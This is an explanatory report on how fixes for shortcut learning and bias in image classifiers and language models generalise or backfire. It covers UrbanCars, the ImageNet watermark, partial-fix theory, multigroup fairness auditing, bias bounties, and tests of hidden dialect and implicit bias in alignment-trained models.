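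Retraining on a model's own errors doesn't require group labels during training. In one version, known as JTT, the developer trains a model briefly, collects the pictures it gets wrong, and then trains a second model in which those pictures count more. If the first model relies on the background, most of its errors will be cars in front of unusual backgrounds, and the second model will learn from them. But Li and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on separate pictures, which does require group labels.

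Last-layer retraining is based on the idea that a biased network may still have learned the right features. Most of a network's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer weights those numbers to produce an answer. The developer freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the last one, using data in which the groups are balanced. This takes little compute, but someone still has to name the groups so that the data can be balanced.

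The table shows how many points lower each model's accuracy was on unusual pictures than on the usual mix. A negative number means its accuracy was higher on the unusual pictures.

| Method | Shortcuts labelled in training | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
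| Group-robust | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-robust | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Equal-sized groups | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Equal-sized groups | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Equal-sized groups | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last layer only | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last layer only | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer only | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
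| Own errors, after one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Own errors, after two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Every method that used labels for one shortcut did worse on the other. With background labels, group-robust training raised accuracy by about 9 points on pictures where only the background was unusual, but lowered it by about 17 points where only the object was unusual. The two kinds of picture are equally common, so the loss outweighed the gain. Training on equal-sized groups with object labels did even worse. Where only the background was unusual, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 33%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

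A model can get worse in this way without putting any more weight on the second shortcut. Suppose it gives the shape of the car a weight of one, and the background and the object a weight of two each. If only the object is unusual, the shape and background outweigh it 3 to 2, and the model answers correctly. If a fix removes the background's weight, the object outweighs the shape 2 to 1, and the model gets the same image wrong. A theorem from 2026 explains the effect more generally.

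The same example suggests why all the fixes helped when both shortcuts were misleading. The right answer now loses by 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so a slightly clearer view of the car could change the result. A developer who looked only at this worst group would see an improvement and could miss the damage to a group 19 times as large.

Retraining on the first model's errors reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other, and which one increased depended on when the first model stopped training. After one pass through the training pictures, the first model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its errors mostly revealed its reliance on the background. After two passes, its answers matched each about 71% of the time, and the second model relied less on the object and more on the background. Two other methods that infer the groups also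 widened one gap.

Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, was an exception. It slightly reduced both gaps, to 12.6 and 9.3 points, without any labels. Its accuracy still dropped by 61.8 points when both shortcuts misled the model. No method that worked without information about the shortcuts came close to removing both.

Even with both labels, the team could keep only about 1% of the training pictures when they made the groups equal in size, because the rarest combination was so rare. Accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. With a third shortcut of the same strength, about one picture in 8,000 would be unusual in all three ways.

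### The watermark on cardboard boxes

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in the ImageNet photographs. They found one that they believe nobody had described before. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a box factory. When the team put a similar watermark on all the test photographs, a standard model's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

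Larger models trained on far more pictures also used the watermark. Adding it raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points for versions of OpenAI's CLIP. One of the collections used to train such models contained watermarked cartons too.

The team then retrained the last layer of a standard model on pictures altered to counter one shortcut at a time. They added watermarks at random, changed the backgrounds, or redrew the pictures in other artistic styles so that texture became unreliable. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when each cue became misleading, and how many it gained on cartons when the watermark was added.

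| Fix aimed at | Watermark | Background | Texture | Gain on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4 | 5.2 | 69.4 | 30 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 5.3 | 69.3 | 14 |
| Background | 25.0 | 4.7 | 68.4 | 36 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 5.7 | 64.0 | 36 |
| All three, with Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 3.8 | 61.0 | 10 |

Li and colleagues count the higher carton figures and some tiny increases elsewhere as further cases of one fix making another shortcut worse. The evidence is much weaker here than in UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 points represents three photographs. The table better supports a milder conclusion, that each fix worked mainly on its own shortcut and did little for the others. Retraining only the last layer also limited how much the model could improve or worsen.

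### An ensemble for known shortcuts

Last Layer Ensemble, in the bottom row, is Li and colleagues' own method. Training one last layer on every kind of altered picture can fail because the alterations interfere with one another. For example, redrawing a picture to disguise its texture can make a watermark stand out more. The team therefore trained a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and one for unaltered pictures. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and gives the matching layer more weight in the answer.

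On UrbanCars, the ensemble's accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was unusual, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were. Its accuracy on the usual mix was 96.7%, less than a point lower than with ordinary training. On ImageNet, the ensemble reduced the damage from all three shortcuts, though a fix aimed only at the watermark handled that shortcut slightly better.

The ensemble doesn't require labels for the background or object in each picture, which makes it practical for large collections. But the developer has to know what kinds of shortcut to expect and how to alter them. Li and colleagues tested it only on shortcuts they had specified in advance, and they cite a proof that no method can remove unknown shortcuts without making some assumption about them.

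## Theory: when a fix reaches cases nobody reported

In the UrbanCars experiment, fixing one shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures in which only the other shortcut was misleading. Alavi used a mathematical model of a classifier with several shortcuts to derive a rule that predicts when this will happen. Other theorists started from groups of people instead of shortcuts and designed methods that find badly served groups nobody has named. Both lines of work give exact conditions under which a fix reaches unflagged cases, but these hold only for classifiers and data that meet certain assumptions.

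### A rule for partial fixes

Each input in Alavi's model contains one true signal, the feature the label is about, and several shortcuts. In a bird photograph, the true signal might be the bird's shape, and the shortcuts might be the background and a watermark. In the training data, the signal and the shortcuts each agree with the label more often than not. To fix a shortcut, the developer retrains the classifier on examples edited so that the shortcut varies at random. For instance, the developer might paste each bird onto a land or water scene chosen by coin toss. The retrained classifier gives the background no weight, because it no longer predicts the label.

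The classifier adds up the evidence from all the features. When the true signal points to the correct label, the score is

M = c + A − D,

where c is the strength of the true signal, A is the total strength of the unfixed shortcuts that agree with the correct label, and D is the total strength of the unfixed shortcuts that disagree with it. The classifier is right if M is above zero and wrong otherwise. In logistic regression, a standard training method, a feature's strength is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the label. A feature that agrees half the time has a strength of zero.

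Suppose the bird's shape has a strength of 1.0, the background 1.5 and the watermark 1.2. These strengths correspond to agreement in 73%, 82% and 77% of training examples. The table gives the score for each kind of photograph under each fix.

| Photographs in which | No fix | Background fixed | Watermark fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
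| Only the background misleads | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 1.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Both mislead | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Before any fix, photographs in which only the watermark is misleading score 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, and the classifier gets them right. After the developer fixes the background, they score 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and it gets them wrong. As in the simplified UrbanCars example, the fix removed a shortcut that had been outweighing the misleading one. Fixing either shortcut alone increases the number of groups the classifier gets wrong from one to two, while fixing both reduces it to zero.

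Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls when a developer fixes one more shortcut. The worst group consists of cases in which every unfixed shortcut misleads, and its score rises by the strength of the shortcut the developer fixes. In the table, fixing the background raises this score from −1.7 to −0.2. The score is still negative, so the classifier still gets the whole group wrong and worst-group accuracy doesn't change.

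A fix can make results worse for a single group. In the model, a group goes from right to wrong exactly when the fixed shortcut had been helping it and its score was positive but no greater than the shortcut's strength. Here the score is 1.3 and the shortcut's strength is 1.5.

A developer doesn't always have to fix every shortcut. If the watermark's strength were 0.8, fixing the background alone would be enough, because the true signal, with a strength of 1, would still outweigh the watermark. In general, the classifier gets every group right once the true signal is stronger than all the unfixed shortcuts combined. The quickest way to reach that point is to fix the strongest shortcuts first. Users complain about the shortcuts they happen to notice, which may not be the strongest.

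In this model, a fix generalises to every case where the same shortcut misleads the classifier, reported or not, as the shared-cause hypothesis predicts. But, as the spot-fix hypothesis predicts, it does not reduce reliance on other shortcuts.

Removing shortcuts also lowers accuracy on familiar data, where they help predict the label. In the example, the original classifier is right on 87% of photographs like those it learned from. With both shortcuts fixed, it is right on only 73%, because the bird's shape points to the wrong label in the other 27%. The table leaves out those photographs.

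The model's assumptions are strong. The classifier must be linear, and both labels must be equally common. The features must be unrelated to one another among examples with the same label, which is unlikely for, say, a women's college and a women's sport on a résumé. The developer must also edit every training example and change only the shortcut.

### Simulations and neural networks

On simulated data that met the assumptions, the rule disagreed with the classifier trained on 100,000 examples in only 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, and every disagreement was a near-tie. When Alavi edited only half the training examples, the classifier kept some weight on the fixed shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred.

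Neural networks don't just add up features, so they provide a harder test. Alavi trained one to tell cats from dogs in small pictures that also contained a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark matched the animal in 95% of the training pictures. The network was right on 99.2% of similar pictures, but its worst-group accuracy was zero. Alavi then retrained it with every combination of fixes, and worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9% when all four marks were fixed. Of the changes in group accuracy that were too large to be chance, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. When a fix removed a mark that pointed to the right animal while another mark was still misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

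One prediction failed. Once the developer has fixed all the misleading marks in a picture, further fixes should not affect accuracy on it, but accuracy on such pictures fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the drop to some pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise and the classifier had been relying on the remaining marks to answer correctly.

In a larger version of this experiment, Alavi tested directly whether fixes generalise. He used eight marks, fixed four, and tested the network on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%, slightly worse than guessing. It fell significantly on 11 of the 15 groups of pictures and improved on none. This is strong evidence that removing some shortcuts doesn't teach a network to avoid shortcuts in general. But Alavi had made the marks independent of one another, so they had no shared cause that a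 fix could remove.

Auditors often test a classifier by changing one feature and checking whether the answer changes. This test also failed on the eight marks. Randomising a single mark changed at most 1.3% of the answers, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, a search based on changed answers found no shortcuts, while a search that measured how far the network's score moved found all eight in every run. So an auditor who swaps "he" for "she" in a biography and gets the same answer can't conclude that the classifier ignores gender.

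The side effects were much milder on real photographs of birds, which Alavi pasted onto land or water scenes and partly covered with watermarks. Fixing only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading. Fixing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Fixing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs and recognised birds well, so a partial fix did far more good than harm.

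#### When the edits go wrong

Alavi could edit these pictures perfectly because they consisted of separate layers. Ordinary developers have to use image-editing software and an automatic checker. If the checker approves an edit that replaced the bird as well as the background, and the label stays the same, the classifier learns not to rely on a bird's shape.

Logistic regression classifies every group correctly as long as the share of such bad edits is below (p − σ(R))/(2p − 1). Here p is the share of training examples in which the true signal agrees with the label, R is the total strength of the unfixed shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ). In the example with a watermark of strength 0.8, a developer who fixes only the background can tolerate 8.9% bad edits, and one who fixes both can tolerate almost 50%. Fixing only the background was also fragile in tests on bird photographs, where 5% bad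 edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

The method did worst on the task most like the biases people complain about. A classifier trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities used gender as a shortcut and was right about only 44.8% of blond men. It is hard to change a person's apparent gender in a photograph without changing anything else. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, no better than before. Two older methods that use labels for each person's sex reached 87.6% and 89.9%, so developers could fix this bias once they knew which group to look at.

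*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a different way a partial fix can backfire in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If developers correct the reward for one superficial feature, training may push the language model towards another. In Alavi's logistic model, by contrast, the weights on the remaining shortcuts stay the same. The shift to another feature isn't always harmful overall, because improvements in the answers may outweigh the harm from the new bias.

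### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

Shortcuts are features of the input, but complaints about bias usually concern groups of people. A company that responds by equalising its results for each reported group may still treat some combination of those groups badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example in which a population contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier approves only Black men and white women.

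| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so an audit of either attribute alone would show no disparity. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Milder versions occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common fixes, including reweighting, often satisfied a fairness rule for single attributes but substantially violated it for combinations of them.

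Auditors can't demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the "group" of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can describe using protected attributes such as race, sex and age. For false positives, they multiply the proportion of the whole population that belongs to the group and should not be flagged (α) by the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate (β), and they limit this product for each group.

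This product gives small groups little protection. If α is 2% and the group's false positive rate is 20 points above the overall rate, the product is 0.004. If α is 50% and the difference is 2 points, the product is 0.010. With a limit of 0.005, the classifier would pass for the small group and fail for the large one. Some such allowance is unavoidable because error rates for small groups are uncertain.

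#### Why searching every combination is hard

Eighteen yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Fifty produce about a quadrillion. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computing time.

Kearns and colleagues proved that no shortcut through the search works in every case. They treat the classifier's decisions as labels and try to predict them from the protected attributes. In the table above, a rule that predicts approval for men and rejection for women matches half the decisions, no better than guessing. A rule that predicts approval only for Black men matches 75%. Any rule that beats guessing describes a group that the classifier treats differently, and every such group provides a rule that beats guessing if it is large enough.

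Finding an unfair group is about as hard as finding a simple rule that predicts slightly better than chance on noisy data, a known problem in learning theory. Under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast method always succeeds at this, even for rules as simple as "Black and female and over 60". An auditor who finds no unfair group therefore can't be certain that none exists. But learning methods with no such guarantee often work well on real data, and because of the proof connecting the two problems, auditors can use these methods to look for unfair groups too.

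The researchers built a training procedure on this idea. One program proposes a classifier, another looks for the group that the classifier treats most unfairly, and the first adjusts the classifier in response. They tested the procedure on crime data from American communities, using 18 protected attributes, and made false positive rates roughly equal across a very large set of groups while keeping the classifier useful.

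### Searching for groups without naming them

This procedure needs to know each person's protected attributes, and companies often don't have them. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, describe a fix that does without them. A classifier is multiaccurate if

E[c(x) × (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α for every c in a large collection.

Here f(x) is the predicted probability, y(x) is the correct answer (0 or 1), and c selects a group, for instance by equaling 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The condition means that predictions are not too high on average for any group in the collection. If the collection also includes −c for every c, they aren't too low either.

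To find the groups, a developer needs a fairly small set of examples with correct answers. A simple model, the auditor, learns to predict the classifier's error f(x) − y(x) from the features of each example. If it succeeds, it has found a group of cases on which the classifier errs in a consistent direction. The method then lowers the classifier's predictions where the auditor predicts they are too high, raises them where it predicts they are too low, and trains a new auditor on the remaining errors. It stops when the auditor finds no pattern in them. The method needs no access to the classifier beyond its predictions, so a customer could apply it to a product whose maker refused to change anything.

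Kim and colleagues tried it on gender classification. They trained a network on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities and tested it on two other collections, including the *Gender Shades* set of parliamentarians. They trained the auditor on 855 of the parliamentarians, without any information about skin colour, and tested the result on 415 others. The table gives the error rates. The last column is for retraining the network's last two layers on the same 855 people, which requires access to the network's internal workings.

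| Group | Original | After the fix | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by more than two thirds, although nobody had identified them to the auditor as a group. In the first round, the auditor gave its highest scores to photographs of women of various skin colours and its lowest to photographs of men in suits, which suggests that the network had learned to associate suits with men. After one correction, the highest scores all went to photographs of darker-skinned women.

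This is better evidence of generalising than most fixes provide, because the method had no list of groups. But the researchers chose a task on which earlier audits had already found bias, and tested for bias against the same groups. The numbers are also small, as the percentages imply that the test included 88 darker-skinned women and that mistakes on them fell from 35 to 11.

The auditor can find a group only if the audit examples include it and those examples' features reveal it. On the other collection, where Black people made up 4.9% of the photographs, the error rate for Black women still fell from 20.4% to 8.2%. The rate for non-Black men rose from 0.6% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove that the method does "no harm", but their guarantee allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a further margin. They expect much smaller increases in practice.

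Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group in the collection. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and a score assigns 0.9 to half of them and 0.1 to the other half at random. The average score matches the repayment rate, so the score can be multiaccurate for the group, but it isn't calibrated, because only 50% of the people with a score of 0.9 repay. The best possible forecast from the available data satisfies both conditions, so a developer can aim for either without giving up much accuracy. Rules that require equal error rates usually reduce accuracy.

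### Paying outsiders to find failures

A company can also invite outsiders to look for badly served groups. Software firms have long paid people who report security flaws, and in 2021 Twitter held a week-long contest, judged by people, to find biases in its image-cropping program. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) designed a version that automatically judges reports and repairs the classifier.

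A participant submits a rule that describes a group, along with a new model that makes fewer mistakes on that group. The new model shows that improvement is possible. Without it, participants could claim rewards for groups such as blurry photographs, on which every model does badly. The organisers test the submission on records that participants haven't seen, so nobody can win by picking out a few unlucky examples.

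If the submission passes, the organisers use the new model for members of the group and keep the existing classifier for everyone else, so predictions outside the group don't change. If the group makes up 10% of the population and the new model reduces the group's error rate from 30% to 20%, overall error falls by 0.1 × 10, or 1 percentage point.

This also explains why the process has to end. If the organisers accept only submissions that reduce overall error by at least 1 percentage point, and the classifier starts with an error rate of 20%, they can accept at most 20 submissions. When the process ends, the classifier is either close to the best possible for the available data or has flaws that no participant can find. If the organisers set rewards in proportion to the improvement, they can also calculate the most they will have to pay.

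If many submissions are tested on the same hidden records, participants could gradually learn what those records contain. In the formal version, participants learn only whether each submission passed, which reveals little about the records. But the formula requires more than 5 million hidden records to judge 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence and catch every one that would reduce overall error by 5 points. A fix for a group that makes up 5% of the population could reduce overall error that much only by cutting the group's error rate from 100% to zero. The formula allows for the worst case, so far fewer records may be enough in practice, but small groups remain hard to protect.

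#### Keeping earlier fixes

Groups overlap, so a new fix can undo an old one. If the organisers first accept a better model for women and later one for people over 60, the system uses the later model for older women, and it may serve them worse. After every update, the system therefore compares the new classifier with all its earlier versions on each group that participants have named. If an earlier version did clearly better for women, the system sends all women back to that version. It repeats these checks until no named group does clearly worse than it did under an earlier version.

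Even with this protection, a named group's error rate can exceed its best earlier level by up to ε/μ, where ε is the smallest improvement the system is meant to detect and μ is the group's share of the population. If ε is 1 point and the group makes up 5% of the population, its error rate could rise 20 points above that level without triggering a repair.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on American census data. They began with a crude model that based its predictions on a single question, then added separate models for up to 11 groups defined by race, sex or age. After they named a group, its error rate on the test records did not go up again, and repairs were common.

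Groups that the researchers had not yet named received no such protection. Their error rates still usually fell as the researchers added models for other groups, which suggests that the fixes generalised to some extent. However, almost any addition would improve such a crude model. In the Oregon income data, though, the error rate for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose significantly when they added models for young and middle-aged people.

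The order of the fixes also mattered. In two runs on employment data from New York, the researchers added the same groups in different orders. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 points, but the error rates for Black residents differed by 6.5 points. If groups are added in the order they complain, the first group to complain can affect how well the classifier works for everyone else.

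In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 2022, 83 students in 36 teams looked for failures in classifiers. Teams that combined their own hunches with automated searches did better than those that relied on automation alone. One of the best teams reduced its classifier's error rate from 28.0% to 17.0% with its first two submissions, which covered men and women separately. Another 13 submissions reduced it by only 0.3 points more, but some helped small groups much more. Among people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business (0.2% of the population), the error rate fell from 22.6% to 14.5%. Some of these late gains may be luck, because the students could see how each attempt scored on the test records.

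A bounty turns unflagged cases into flagged ones until participants can't find any more, but it doesn't make any single fix generalise. The result therefore depends on who takes part and what the company does with their reports. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) relays concerns that companies have a conflict of interest when they run their own contests, and little incentive to act on the findings.

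### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Multiaccuracy and bias bounties both measure errors against the labels in data already collected. If the labels are wrong, as in the hospital risk score that predicted cost, a model that reproduces them perfectly will pass. If a group is missing from the data, nobody can show that the classifier fails it. A bounty could also reward a participant for adding a shortcut, since a feature that predicts well in the training data will also predict well in hidden records from the same source. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct for gathering the wrong dataset. They add that if a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the organisers have good reason to collect new data on that group.

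Alavi proves a stricter limit, building on the earlier point that two causal accounts can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that in a bank's records, a steady job and an address in a certain district each usually predict whether someone repaid a loan. Either feature could be the true signal and the other a shortcut. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for applicants who have one feature but not the other.

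When an applicant's job and address point to different predictions, the true signal is right and the shortcut is wrong. A classifier that follows the job for 80% of these applicants will be 80% accurate on them if the job is the true signal and 20% accurate if the address is. The two figures add up to 100% for any classifier, so its accuracy on these applicants must be 50% or less under at least one of the explanations. More records from the same bank would not show which explanation is right.

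To choose between them, the bank needs information from outside its records, such as results from another city or an expert's judgement about what makes people repay. Developers make such a judgement whenever they edit the background of a photograph and keep the label, because they assume the background doesn't matter. Alavi derives an upper limit on a classifier's error under such edits. For the bird photographs, the limit was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was between 1.6% and 1.8%. The limit applies only to the edits the developer tried, so it gives no assurance about a shortcut nobody has thought of.

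Complaints also give the company outside information. When a user reports a wrong label on a photograph, the company learns something that its training data may not contain, but usually about only one of the features the classifier relies on.

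## Tests of language models trained against bias

Employers can now use a large language model for work that once required a purpose-built classifier, such as screening job applications. The model acts as a classifier when a user asks it for a score or a "yes" or "no". It learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of human writing, and it also picks up the prejudices in that writing.

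Developers train language models further before release, often with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Steps like this that make a model more helpful and less harmful are called alignment training. Open stereotypes are the flagged cases, because raters can easily spot them. The unflagged cases are judgements in which only a name, a dialect or a college indicates a person's race or sex.

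### Changing one trait at a time

Most of the evidence comes from paired tests. Researchers give a model two versions of a text that differ in only one detail, such as an applicant's name, and compare the answers. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them matching applications under different names.

Suppose researchers submit 1,000 résumés to a screening model, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model invites both versions of 400 résumés and neither version of 500. It invites only the woman's version of 60 and only the man's version of 40. The invitation rate is 46% for women and 44% for men, a gap of 2 points. The 900 pairs with matching answers don't show which gender the model favors, so a significance test compares 60 with 40. A split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the model had no preference.

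The answer differed for 100 résumés, or 10%, although the gap was only 2 points. If 50 of those differences had gone in each direction, the gap would have been zero, but the answer would still have changed with the name for 100 applicants. Some of the differences may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

### Dialect in place of race

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, published in Nature later that year), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues changed the dialect of a text without mentioning race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, so that "I be so happy", for example, became "I am so happy". They asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to complete a sentence about the kind of person who would say each version, and compared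 the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

For each word x, the measure is the average of log(p(x | dialect)/p(x | standard)) over the tweets. The logarithm is 0.69 if "lazy" is twice as likely after the dialect version, and zero if it is equally likely after both.

The words GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it about African Americans directly, the top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since 1933. Further tests indicated that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar couldn't explain the results.

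African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Real courts would have more evidence than a tweet, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice.

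Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback had changed. The table gives the average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the five words each model associated most strongly with the group.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
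| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more favourable, but the hidden ones barely changed. The improvement of 0.12 in the second row has a margin of error of about 0.4, so human feedback may have made the hidden stereotypes slightly better or slightly worse, but it improved them far less than the 1.27 in the first row. The comparison involves only two models, which may also have differed in other ways. Larger models understood the dialect better and stated fewer open stereotypes, but they showed more hidden prejudice.

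Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filtered out and trained against open racism because everybody recognises it, but had no measures against the hidden kind. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) points out that the people whose preferences guide the training have implicit biases too, so their feedback may also be at fault. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often disfavour texts in African American English and are about 4% less accurate on them on average. If so, the training has the same weakness as Perspective's labels, which came from raters who misjudged the dialect.

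No rerun of the dialect test on models released in 2026 appears to have been published. The closest study is *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from 2024. It gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, all alignment-trained, and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they scored the standard version as more articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the difference between paired scores. The gap for determination was negligible.

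When the models rated both versions together, as they might when ranking candidates, most gaps grew. The average increase was 52% for DeepSeek-V3, but some other versions of Llama showed no consistent increase. Labelling the dialects widened the gaps in these comparisons further for two of the three models. This seems to conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are more favourable when race is explicit, but they asked models what African Americans are like, whereas this test named the dialect of a tweet.

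### Word associations

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people state, from implicit bias, which appears in their automatic associations. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words on a screen, and many sort faster when the pairings match a stereotype. Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the test for language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the final version of which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025.

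GPT-4 had done well on explicit tests. For example, when a question gave too little information for a definite answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels after each. To score the responses, they calculated the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype, added the two shares and subtracted 1, so 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

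In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1. Across eight models, the team found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

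Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 tended to recommend white candidates for an executive job and Black candidates for a secretarial one. These biases were weaker than the word associations, and models declined to answer in about 20% of the tests.

All eight models had received alignment training, so the study couldn't show what the training had changed. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligned but Blind* using Llama 3, which Meta had released both with and without alignment training. Before the training, the larger version of the model agreed with 49.6% of statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits. Afterwards it agreed with 8.1%. But when it had to assign such words to either "black" or "white", the share it assigned to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A model with no preference would assign 50% to "black".

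This is probably because "black" and "white" are also colours. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time. Measurements inside a smaller version of Llama 3 indicated that, in ambiguous contexts, the trained model represented "black" and "white" more as colours than as races. Replacing these representations with ones taken from a phrase about race reduced the share of negative words given to "black" from 97.3% to 71.2%. The researchers suspect that what the model has learned about racial bias takes effect only when it represents the subject as race.

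This also casts some doubt on the original test. A model that treats "black" as a colour may pair it with "awful" more because of phrases such as "a black mood" than because of any association with Black people. But the ambiguity can't explain the results for gender or GPT-4's job recommendations, which involved people's names.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models, most from 2025. They used 15 stereotypes on which the earlier models had shown consistent bias, and compared the newer models' ordinary answers with those they gave after writing out intermediate reasoning steps.

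| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four families were still clearly biased. Reasoning removed more than two thirds of the bias for GPT and Claude but made almost no difference for Gemini and Llama. The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause of GPT's improvement.

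Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between the word "cause" and unpleasant things. Reasoning may therefore help GPT and Claude apply what they learned about stereotypes in alignment training, though Apsel and Jones did not examine the reasoning itself. Scores for skin tone and body weight hardly changed, which fits Sun and colleagues' explanation, since words such as "dark" and "fat" have other common meanings.

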